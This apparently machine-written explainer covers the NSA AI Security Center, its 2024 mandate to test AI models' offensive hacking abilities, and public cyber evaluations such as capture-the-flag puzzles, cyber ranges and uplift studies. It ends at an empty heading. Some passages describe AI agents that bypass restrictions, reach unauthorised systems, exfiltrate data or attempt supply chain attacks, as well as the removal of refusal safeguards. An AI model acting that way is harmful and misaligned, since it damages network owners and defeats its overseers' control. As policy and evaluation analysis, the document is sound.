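# The NSA AI Security Center and the classified testing of frontier AI models' hacking abilities

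## What is the NSA AI Security Center?

The AI Security Center (AISC) is a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). It works to protect artificial intelligence systems from theft, tampering and misuse, especially the systems that the American armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their suppliers depend on. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the Center in September 2023. Since October 2026 the agency's website has listed it as the Super Intelligence Security Center. It matters to AI policy mainly because President Biden also assigned it, in October 2024, to run classified tests of how much AI models could help someone break into computer networks.

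The NSA's published material on the Center barely mentions that job and makes it sound like a purely defensive office. The mismatch is less strange given that the NSA has long done both defence and espionage.

### The agency around it

The NSA makes and breaks codes for the US government. It belongs to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The NSA has two missions, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence means collecting and reading the electronic signals of foreign targets, from phone and data traffic to radars and weapons systems. The NSA says it collects signals intelligence only on international terrorists and foreign powers, organisations and persons.

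As part of its cybersecurity mission, the NSA tries to keep intruders out of national security systems. These are government networks that hold classified information or that military and intelligence work otherwise depends on, according to an agency press release quoted in OODA Loop's *National Security Memorandum 8 Gives NSA Director Centralized National Security Systems Portfolio*. The agency also helps protect the defence industrial base, the companies that make weapons and equipment for the military. In a release on quantum computing, the NSA (2026) says it offers contractors help finding weak points that an outsider could reach, a service that blocks connections to malicious internet addresses, and threat intelligence.

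The director has a personal duty here as "National Manager" for national security systems. President Trump restated the role in his memo of 12 June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the memo strengthened the role.

The NSA's director is responsible for the government's most sensitive networks and, since 2010, has also commanded US Cyber Command, the part of the military that fights in computer networks. Nakasone held both posts from 2018 to 2024, according to *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026). General Joshua Rudd was confirmed to both in March 2026. The two organisations share resources and a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). The NSA therefore works alongside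 a command that carries out offensive cyber operations, meaning break-ins to other people's networks in order to spy, disrupt or destroy. The NSA also has its own elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, which dates from the 1990s and which the agency recently revived.

Much of this work is classified, which means the government restricts access to it because it judges that disclosure would damage national security. Classification levels run from confidential to top secret. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance and a job-related reason. The public may learn that a classified test exists and who ordered it, but never learn what the test contains or how any model scored.

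### How the Center came about

Nakasone announced AISC on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. The Center grew out of an internal NSA study of AI. He said the study's main finding was that the agency had to pay more attention to securing the technology. Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023) reported the two reasons he gave. Owners of national security systems and defence contractors were increasingly buying and building AI, and putting it into weapons and cyber defences. Adversaries were also developing their own AI, and the NSA expected them to start looking for weaknesses in American and allied systems. *NSA AI Security Center*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, quotes a news report that is slightly more specific, saying the study named the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The study does not seem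 to have been published, so its reasoning is known only from secondhand accounts.

Nakasone planned for the Center to bring together the AI security work already under way in various parts of the NSA, according to *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), an article from the Defense Department's news service. He said the Center would work with American industry, the national laboratories, universities, the rest of the intelligence community and the Defense Department, and some foreign governments. It had no date for becoming fully operational.

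Nakasone put AISC inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that deals with private companies, so it started out on the defensive side of the agency. Its first tasks were to use foreign intelligence to work out who threatened AI systems and how, to write guidelines and ways of evaluating AI security, and to help companies stop foreign spies from stealing their inventions.

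Some form of testing was part of the plan from the beginning. The Washington Times (2023) described the future Center as the NSA's main hub for "scrutinizing and testing AI", and Nakasone listed "evaluation methodology" among its products. But in both accounts the purpose was to help the national security community adopt AI safely. Testers with that purpose want to know whether a tool leaks secrets or breaks under attack. At the launch, nobody seems to have raised the separate question of how good the tool would be at attacking others.

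AISC may not stay in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. In September 2026 Matishak reported, citing anonymous sources, that Rudd was replacing the NSA's directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Rudd had given the agency 30 days to start working under the new structure, and a former official expected the five centers to be fully working by January. It was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, told a conference in October that an overhaul of this kind was "probably necessary", though the result would depend on how the agency carried it out. AISC could plausibly end up under either the cybersecurity or the AI mission center. The NSA's website still places it in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

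### Leaders, staff and money

Tahira Mammen is the only AISC chief named in public records. *Tahira Mammen*, a biography from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a professional association, lists her as acting chief from December 2023. She joined the NSA in 2005 through a programme for mathematicians. She then spent more than a decade in computer network operations, a military term that covers attack and espionage as well as defence, and later ran cybersecurity at the agency's Texas site. That background is useful for judging whether an AI model can hack, although the biography describes her task at AISC as getting the agency to adopt secure AI.

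By September 2024, the agency was calling her the Center's chief rather than its acting chief, in the notes to a podcast episode on its web page *Artificial Intelligence*. FedScoop's undated profile, *Tahira Mammen*, also describes her as in charge. The Center's current web page does not name a chief, so it is hard to be sure that she still holds the post.

The same page gives no headcount or budget for AISC. This is normal for the NSA, whose spending is in the secret part of the intelligence budget. By contrast, Cyber Command, which shares the Fort Meade campus, asked Congress for $5 million for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) takes both figures from published budget documents. AISC has no published budget line, and an outsider can't tell whether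 it employs twenty people or several hundred.

### Why it has a new name

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, across the federal government, the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. A week earlier, Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

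The NSA then adopted the new name within three weeks. The menu beside its 1 October press release still listed an "Artificial Intelligence Security Center", but by 20 October its releases used the new name. NIST's AI center, a civilian body that also tests models, has a new name too.

None of this changed what the Center does. The order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. But the label is confusing, because AI developers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. The office on the NSA's website is the one set up in 2023, and "SI" on its page means any AI system, but a newcomer could easily think the agency had created an office to deal with machines smarter than people.

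### What the Center is for, in its own words

The NSA AI Security Center aims to promote the "secure development, integration, and adoption" of AI in national security systems and the defence industrial base, according to the agency's page *Super Intelligence Security Center*. Its three tenets are to detect and counter AI vulnerabilities that affect the United States and its allies, to build partnerships with industry and experts, and to "develop, evaluate and promote" good practice in AI security.

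The page defines AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", the same phrase Nakasone used in 2023. The page doesn't explain the three verbs, but common attacks illustrate them. A model learns the wrong thing when an attacker slips corrupted examples into its training data. It does the wrong thing when someone gives it an input designed to make it misbehave, and it reveals the wrong thing when someone uses a series of questions to extract secret material. The NSA presents AI security as an extension of ordinary secure software development that must also protect the training data, the training tools, and the finished model and its abilities.

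The page doesn't mention testing models' ability to attack other people's computers, though some of its wording could suggest it. The staff bring a "hacker mindset" to defense, look for flaws in AI systems, and "evaluate" a set of practices. Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, described the Center in much the same way in 2024, in remarks that the U.S. Air Force published. He saw its value in protecting intellectual property and in defending models so that people use them properly.

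This omission proves little about the Center's actual work, because an intelligence agency has obvious reasons to keep a classified testing programme off a page meant for prospective partners. Anyone who wants to show that AISC tests models for hacking ability therefore has to look for evidence in presidential orders and reporting, and check whether each piece concerns the Center or only the NSA as a whole.

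### Security of AI and danger from AI

People in this field use "AI security" for two different concerns. One is the security of AI, which means protecting AI systems from what somebody might do to them. For example, a foreign intelligence service might break into an American laboratory and copy the files that make up its best model. The laboratory would be the victim, and the remedy would be to protect the files better. Nakasone warned of this kind of theft at the launch, when he said that foreign actors must not be able to "steal America's innovative AI capabilities".

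Danger from AI is the harm an AI system might do to others or help someone do. For example, the AI is the intruder rather than the target when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) finds a flaw in a machine that the agent's user never meant it to touch, and gets in.

Testing a model for hacking ability falls under danger from AI. Testers want to know how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities, which does not depend on how well the model's own files are secured. The question matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Private companies make these models and sell access to them widely, so any skill they have at offensive cyber operations is potentially available to many people.

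The two concerns overlap in practice. The theft of a model matters much more if the model is good at hacking, so deciding how heavily to guard it depends partly on knowing what it can do. The US government now treats the two concerns together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI as framing the technology both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. This overlap is probably the best argument for giving hacking tests to an office that the NSA built to protect AI, but the argument is an inference that the agency does not make on the Center's page.

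### What the Center publishes

The center's public output is mostly free, unclassified guidance written with other agencies. In April 2024 it issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, advice for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else. It wrote this with the FBI, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. In May 2025 the same group, without Canada, published advice on protecting the data that goes into AI systems, including how to guard against data that an attacker has tampered with.

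On 20 October 2026, AISC released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* with CISA, NIST's AI center and others. The guidance deals with what the agencies call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) gives examples of agents that get around restrictions to reach systems they have no permission to use, move sensitive data to places where it should not be, or find and exploit vulnerabilities to break in. The document sets out ten practices to help organisations plan for, recognise, contain and report such incidents.

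The Center put its name to this paper about the dangers of AI, particularly AI systems that hack. The paper advises organisations that run their own tests on what to do when a test goes wrong. It does not measure how well a given model can hack, which is what the White House had asked the Center to do two years earlier.

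## What did the October 2024 memorandum tell the Center to build?

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. Its two-sentence subsection 3.3(f)(ii) gave the NSA, acting through AISC, 120 days to develop the capability for "rapid systematic classified testing" of AI models' ability to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". The tests had to assess how far AI systems, "if misused, could accelerate offensive cyber operations".

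The memorandum makes the NSA responsible for this work, in coordination with the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a civilian body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has since been renamed twice. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a summary by the Washington think tank CSIS, instead lists the work among AISI's tasks.

### Where the memorandum came from

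NSM-25 originated in Executive Order 14110, an order on safe and trustworthy AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.8 required the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy to send him a proposed memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work within 270 days, by 26 July 2024 (Federal Register, 2023). Biden signed the finished version about three months after that deadline.

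Section 4.8 called for guidance on how national security agencies should adopt AI, and for action against foreign adversaries who might use AI to threaten the United States. It doesn't mention testing commercial models for hacking ability. Hacking comes up elsewhere in the order, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which is roughly a large general-purpose model that is very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One example is a model that enables powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.

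The order also required developers of such models to report safety test results to the government. Until official guidance on testing existed, this included the results of any tests of whether a model could discover vulnerabilities and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Under NSM-25, the NSA would also run its own tests.

### What each phrase asked for

AISC could have complied with the instruction to develop a testing capability by hiring staff, writing tests and setting up computers, without ever testing a model. Biden required more of AISI, which had to seek, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release. But subsection 3.3(c) says the NSA and other agencies should establish "enduring" capabilities, so a one-off exercise would not have been enough.

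The memorandum doesn't specify how quickly "rapid" testing must be done. The obvious reason for speed is that a company may release a model soon after finishing it, so the results of a six-month test would arrive when the public was already using the model. The memorandum doesn't define "systematic" either. It presumably means giving every model the same tasks under the same conditions, so that testers can compare the results. An expert who spends an afternoon trying out a new model may learn a lot, but won't necessarily be able to tell whether it is more dangerous than an earlier one.

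"Classified" could apply to the test questions, the computers, the results or all of them. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, defended classified testing in a CNAS (2024) commentary on the memorandum. He argued that specialised data can make a model much better at a task and that governments hold much of the relevant data. He also warned that other countries might mistake the tests for work on offensive capabilities.

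The White House had the same worry about chemical and biological tests, and told the agencies planning them to consider safeguards against such misunderstanding. The NSA's task includes no such instruction. This omission is odd because the agency shares a campus and a director with Cyber Command, so a foreign government would have good reason to be suspicious of hacking tests there.

A model might "generate" a threat by writing a working exploit for a flaw that nobody had noticed, or "exacerbate" one by helping a ransomware gang attack ten companies at once instead of one. "Detect" seems out of place, since a model that spots attacks helps the defender, and the matching passages on nuclear, chemical and biological risks use only "generate or exacerbate". The simplest explanation is that the NSA also defends networks and wanted to know what models could do for defenders. Because the list uses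 "and/or", AISC could arguably have satisfied it with tests of only one of the three.

The second sentence deals only with misuse. It calls for measuring "the degree" to which a model could speed up attacks, so a pass-or-fail result wouldn't be enough. People who test AI models call this uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. If one team of experienced hackers needs ten days to break into a practice network, and an equally good team with the model needs four, the uplift is six days.

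That figure depends heavily on who is on the team. Beginners might never get in by themselves. A model that got them in would have made a new attack possible, which is arguably worse than accelerating one they could already carry out. NSM-25 doesn't specify whether AISC should design its tests around beginners, criminal gangs or foreign intelligence services, and the results could vary greatly depending on which group it chose.

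"If misused" also suggests a person with bad intentions, so it doesn't fit an AI agent that breaks into a system its user never meant it to touch. AISC's 2026 guidance dealt with this kind of incident. AISI's task did cover this possibility, because it included testing whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior".

Testing a model's hacking ability counts as "AI safety" rather than "AI security" under NSM-25's definitions, but Biden gave the work to an AI security office.

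### What the text left open

The task refers simply to "AI models". NSM-25 is mostly about frontier models, but this subsection doesn't limit AISC to them or to American models. If a Chinese company had published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, AISC could have downloaded and tested the model without asking anybody.

The NSA needed a company's agreement to test a model that the company kept private. Subsection 3.3(c) describes the classified testing as "voluntary", and the memorandum gave the NSA no power to demand a model. During the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI for U.S. National Security* (2024), a reporter asked whether the administration would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into firm obligations. An official replied that the administration was discussing proposals with Congress, and that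 the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments.

The public text also doesn't explain how a willing company would give the NSA access. Defense One (2026), writing about later talks between the agency and AI companies, pointed out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through a service that the company controls, but secret test questions could then end up on the company's computers. It might also run a copy inside a government system, which would require the company to trust an intelligence agency with its most valuable files.

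AISI, which was to be the government's main contact with AI developers, already had agreements with two companies for access to major new models before and after release, according to the law firm Covington. NSM-25 doesn't say whether the NSA could use those agreements.

The memorandum also did not set a score at which a model counts as dangerous. Subsection 3.3(e)(iv) comes closest. If AISI or another agency decides that somebody could use a dual-use foundation model to harm public safety significantly, AISI must send the developer the finding and any recommendations for reducing the risk. The memorandum did not oblige the developer to follow them or to delay the release, so even a terrible result in AISC's tests could have led only to a discussion with the developer.

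### The Energy Department got more detailed instructions

The next paragraph of NSM-25 gave the Energy Department a similar job on nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons. These instructions are much more detailed and mention, for example, red-teaming, in which people probe a system as an attacker would.

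| | NSA, through AISC | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "Shall develop" the capability within 120 days | "Shall seek to develop" the capability within 120 days |
| Methods | Classified tests, with no methods named | Classified and unclassified tests, including automated tests with regular updates and human-led red-teaming |
| Getting the models | No instructions | Technical and legal arrangements for fast, secure transfer of government, open-weight and company-owned models |
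| First evaluation | None required | Initial evaluations of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after NNSA gets access |
| Versions to test | No instructions | The model without major changes and, where appropriate, a version modified to perform better |
| Reports | A general yearly report on all its work under NSM-25 | A yearly assessment for the President, with findings on each model, any need for corrective action, and the adequacy of the tests |

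The row on versions matters because testing a different version could change the result. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but an adversary who obtains the weights can train the refusals away. Testers who try only the released version may therefore underestimate what that adversary could do with the model. The Energy Department had instructions to address this problem where appropriate, while the NSA's published task leaves the matter to the agency.

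The NSA had to report on everything it had done under NSM-25 within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, and then every year for at least five years. It would send these reports to the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department, which would attach them in full to their own reports to the President. But the NSA didn't have to list the models it had tested or judge whether its tests were any good. The American Civil Liberties Union complained more broadly about reporting on the government's use of AI, saying national security agencies were being "left to police themselves", according to Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development*.

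The NSA's duty was stricter in one respect, because it had to develop the capability while the Energy Department only had to try. A year earlier, Executive Order 14110 had already required the department to build tools for assessing whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. That order allowed the work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats", a limit that the NSA's published task doesn't have.

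The two agencies also differ in how much they say in public. The day after the White House released NSM-25, the Department of Energy publicized NNSA's leading role in testing frontier models for nuclear risk (*DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, 2024).

The NSA may have received equally detailed instructions in secret. NSM-25 has a classified annex on "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. An official on the White House press call said the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". It seems to contain orders, because the memorandum's section on yearly reports requires agencies to report on the "taskings" the annex gives them. Instructions to test how much a model would help a foreign hacker would fit an annex about adversary threats, though this is a guess. The comparison with the Energy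 Department therefore shows only that the NSA's public instructions were thin.

### Testing for danger and testing before buying

Subsection 3.3(f)(i) required every agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing them, "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information". That qualification mattered a lot for AISC, which could share classified results only with AISI staff cleared to see them. Nothing in the memorandum required an unclassified version for everybody else.

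Even so, a worrying result from AISC could have reached the White House, because AISI had to send the President a report at least once a year summarising the safety assessments of frontier models that it had run or received from others. It is less clear whether AISI could have handled the job. Colin Shea-Blymyer, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the division of roles between AISI and "expert agencies" such as the NSA unclear, and thought AISI was short of money and staff.

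Agencies also test models to decide whether to buy them. Subsection 3.3(d) left them free to do this, even before a model's public release. It also put the evaluation of models for the government's own national security use outside AISI's responsibilities.

The two kinds of testing could look identical from the outside. Suppose NSA testers find that a new model is excellent at finding flaws in internet routers. In a safety test, that result is a warning about what criminals or foreign spies could do with the model, but for an agency that breaks into foreign networks, it's a reason to buy it. The testers might use the same tasks and machines for both purposes, yet on the most likely reading of NSM-25, they were required to share only the safety result with AISI. A news story about the NSA testing a model therefore doesn't show, without more detail, that AISC was doing the work assigned in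 subsection 3.3(f)(ii).

### Did the Center meet its deadline?

The 120 days ended on 21 February 2025, a month into President Trump's second term. Vivek Chilukuri had warned in the CNAS commentary that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on whether the next administration continued the work. After the election, Covington thought that Trump might rescind, replace or keep the memorandum.

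Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service. But NSM-25 was a separate document and stayed in force until the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it in June 2026, so AISC's orders still applied when its deadline arrived.

The NSA does not seem to have said publicly whether AISC had built the testing capability by then. The 2025 entries on the NSA's AI news page include the May guidance on data security and December advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as factory machinery. NSM-25 had also asked the NSA, through AISC, for unclassified guidance on weaknesses in AI systems, so there is public evidence that the Center did that part of its work. The lack of public evidence about the hacking tests proves little, as with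 the Center's web page. The agency's July 2025 report should have covered the question, but it does not appear to be public.

Events in 2026 offer a weak hint. On 2 June, Trump signed an order telling the NSA's director and two other officials to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber abilities (quoted in Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Two months later, Defense One reported that the NSA was helping to carry out the order, and that an agency official had not disclosed whether any developer had given the NSA access to an unreleased model.

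The word "develop" in the new order suggests that AISC didn't already have a finished system that satisfied the White House. But the order also involved the Treasury and CISA, and it may have called for a new process in addition to tests that AISC already had. An agency with so many professional hackers probably built something in 120 days, but outsiders can't tell whether AISC had a few improvised exercises by February 2025 or the rapid, systematic testing that Biden had ordered.

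## How can a model's hacking ability be tested, and what does classification add?

The NSA has not published its tests, so the methods described here come from organisations that evaluate models more openly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that NSM-25 called the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates models for the US government, and the AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes what companies do. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AISC's tests probably resemble these, but that is a guess.

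### The main kinds of test

The simplest test is a written exam. Testers give a model multiple-choice or open questions about computer security, and a program usually marks the answers. Exams are cheap to run, and anybody can repeat them on the next model and compare the scores. But they only measure what a model knows, and a model that can explain a type of software flaw perfectly may still be unable to find one.

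In a security puzzle that hackers call a "capture the flag" exercise, the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, inside a small isolated system that has a weakness. The model has to find the weakness and retrieve the flag. A program called a scaffold runs the model's commands and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next command. This continues until the model finds the flag or reaches a limit, usually set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

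Puzzles are easy to score, and testers can make them harder as models improve. However, a puzzle always has a flag to find, while a real intruder often has no such assurance. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a model's training data may have included published solutions. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about why the British institute moved on to larger tests, Ghanem (2025) says that puzzles poorly represent defenders who are watching for intruders.

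Testers can also give a model real software. ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, uses recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the model gets a vulnerable version of the software along with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. This measures whether a model can exploit a known flaw, not whether it could have found the flaw itself.

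In a discovery test, the model tries to find flaws that nobody has reported, known as zero-days. This is closer to what worries governments, but it is harder to score because if the model finds nothing, the tester can't easily tell whether the model is weak or the software is sound. Neither kind of test covers the rest of an attack, such as moving from one machine to another inside a network.

A cyber range tests whether a model can get from a starting point to a goal by itself in an isolated imitation of a whole network. For example, the British institute's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to CAISI (2026). The model has to plan, remember what it has learned and recover from dead ends. But this range has no security staff to remove the model and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders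 deliberately left a route open.

In an uplift study, testers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how they do. This comes closest to answering the question in NSM-25 of how far a model could speed up attacks "if misused". But the result depends on how long the volunteers have to learn to use the model, and it is weak evidence of what an AI agent could do without human help.

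Experts can also probe a model without a fixed script. They may notice something that nobody thought to test for, but one expert's results are hard to compare with another's.

### What public tests have found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. That figure is an average over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos also made ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step test, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to finish the test, which it did three times, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

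Mythos could not finish the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office-network sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

The AI Security Institute later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be partly luck. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The new success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

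In July 2026, CAISI published scores for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and compared it with three American models. The puzzle test in the table, CTF-Archive, has 285 tasks. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, and the range within two standard errors of a score is roughly a 95% interval.

| Model | ExploitBench score (%) | CTF-Archive puzzles solved (%) |
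|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 score nearly the same at building exploits but 22 points apart on puzzles. Mythos is far ahead of GPT-5.5 on exploits but may be no better at puzzles. Someone who ran only the exploit test would therefore worry about different models than someone who ran only the puzzle test.

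Later in July, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It solved The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, which the best models achieved on about 20 of the 41 tasks. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access.

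The most striking public result came on 1 December 2026, when the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately built way through. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and the older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

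Twelve successes out of twelve are much more informative than three out of ten, because they put the true success rate above roughly 74%. But that rate applies only to this range under these conditions. The testers had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, that the network had no cloud systems or real users, and that a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended.

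Irregular, a private testing company, reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The British institute had also built Zero Energy to be well protected. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations meant different things by a hardened target. The Frontier Model Forum had already noted that the industry has little agreement on what counts as best-practice security.

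### Models are outgrowing the tests

A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that their results no longer show which is more capable. *The AI Security Landscape*, congressional testimony by the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), says many public hacking tests were close to this point by June 2026. Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of puzzles. ExploitBench was further from saturation in July, when CAISI's top score was 57%. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 100%.

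The British institute has had the same problem with its own puzzles. It measures how long a task would take a human expert, then estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes in the institute's test set-up. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

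The AI Security Institute couldn't say how much better, because it had too few hard tasks. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. The institute had also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, it found that success rates were too high to calculate the figure at all.

Zero Energy was meant to solve this problem. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and two models beat it the first time anyone used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, as Constantin reported.

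Some testers think public tests were never very informative. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, called them "useless" in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026). His company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking test within four weeks, with some extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if customers distrust free benchmarks. But a month earlier, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a milder version of the same point, warning that artificial test environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform.

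Secrecy wouldn't prevent saturation, because models can improve enough to solve tests they have never seen. If AISC built a set of tests by its deadline in February 2025, when no model could solve the British institute's expert puzzles, much of that set is probably obsolete. For its results to stay useful, the Center would have to keep building harder tests, which takes a permanent staff.

### How hard did the testers try?

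A score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to get the best performance from a model, such as by giving it better tools, clearer instructions, more computing power or more attempts. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. On a well-known programming test, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', which CAISI thinks is probably due to differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

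CAISI tested the American models without their outer safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. But it left in place the refusals that developers train into the model itself, so its scores may still understate what somebody who stole the weights could do.

The number of attempts can change the verdict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 10% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%:

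1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

So a tester who allows 20 attempts has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one break-in, compared with 41% for a tester who allows five. Two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it can break in, without either having made a mistake.

The 88% is the more relevant figure if an attacker can afford to keep trying. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, and 20 attempts at that price would cost about $3,400, which many criminals could probably afford. Prices are also falling. Open-weight models have matched the hacking performance of the best closed models from about four months earlier at a fraction of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

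The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not be true. If the model lacks one essential skill, it will fail at the same place every time, and extra attempts won't help. On a real network, a failed attempt might also alert the defenders, who would then block the next one. The 88% is therefore a better estimate for an unguarded practice network than for a bank's network.

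The time and tokens allowed for each attempt can also affect the result. Mythos was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and the AI Security Institute expected it to do better with a higher limit. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9. A useful report on a model would therefore give the number of attempts, the time and token limits, and the success rate.

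### How many people took part?

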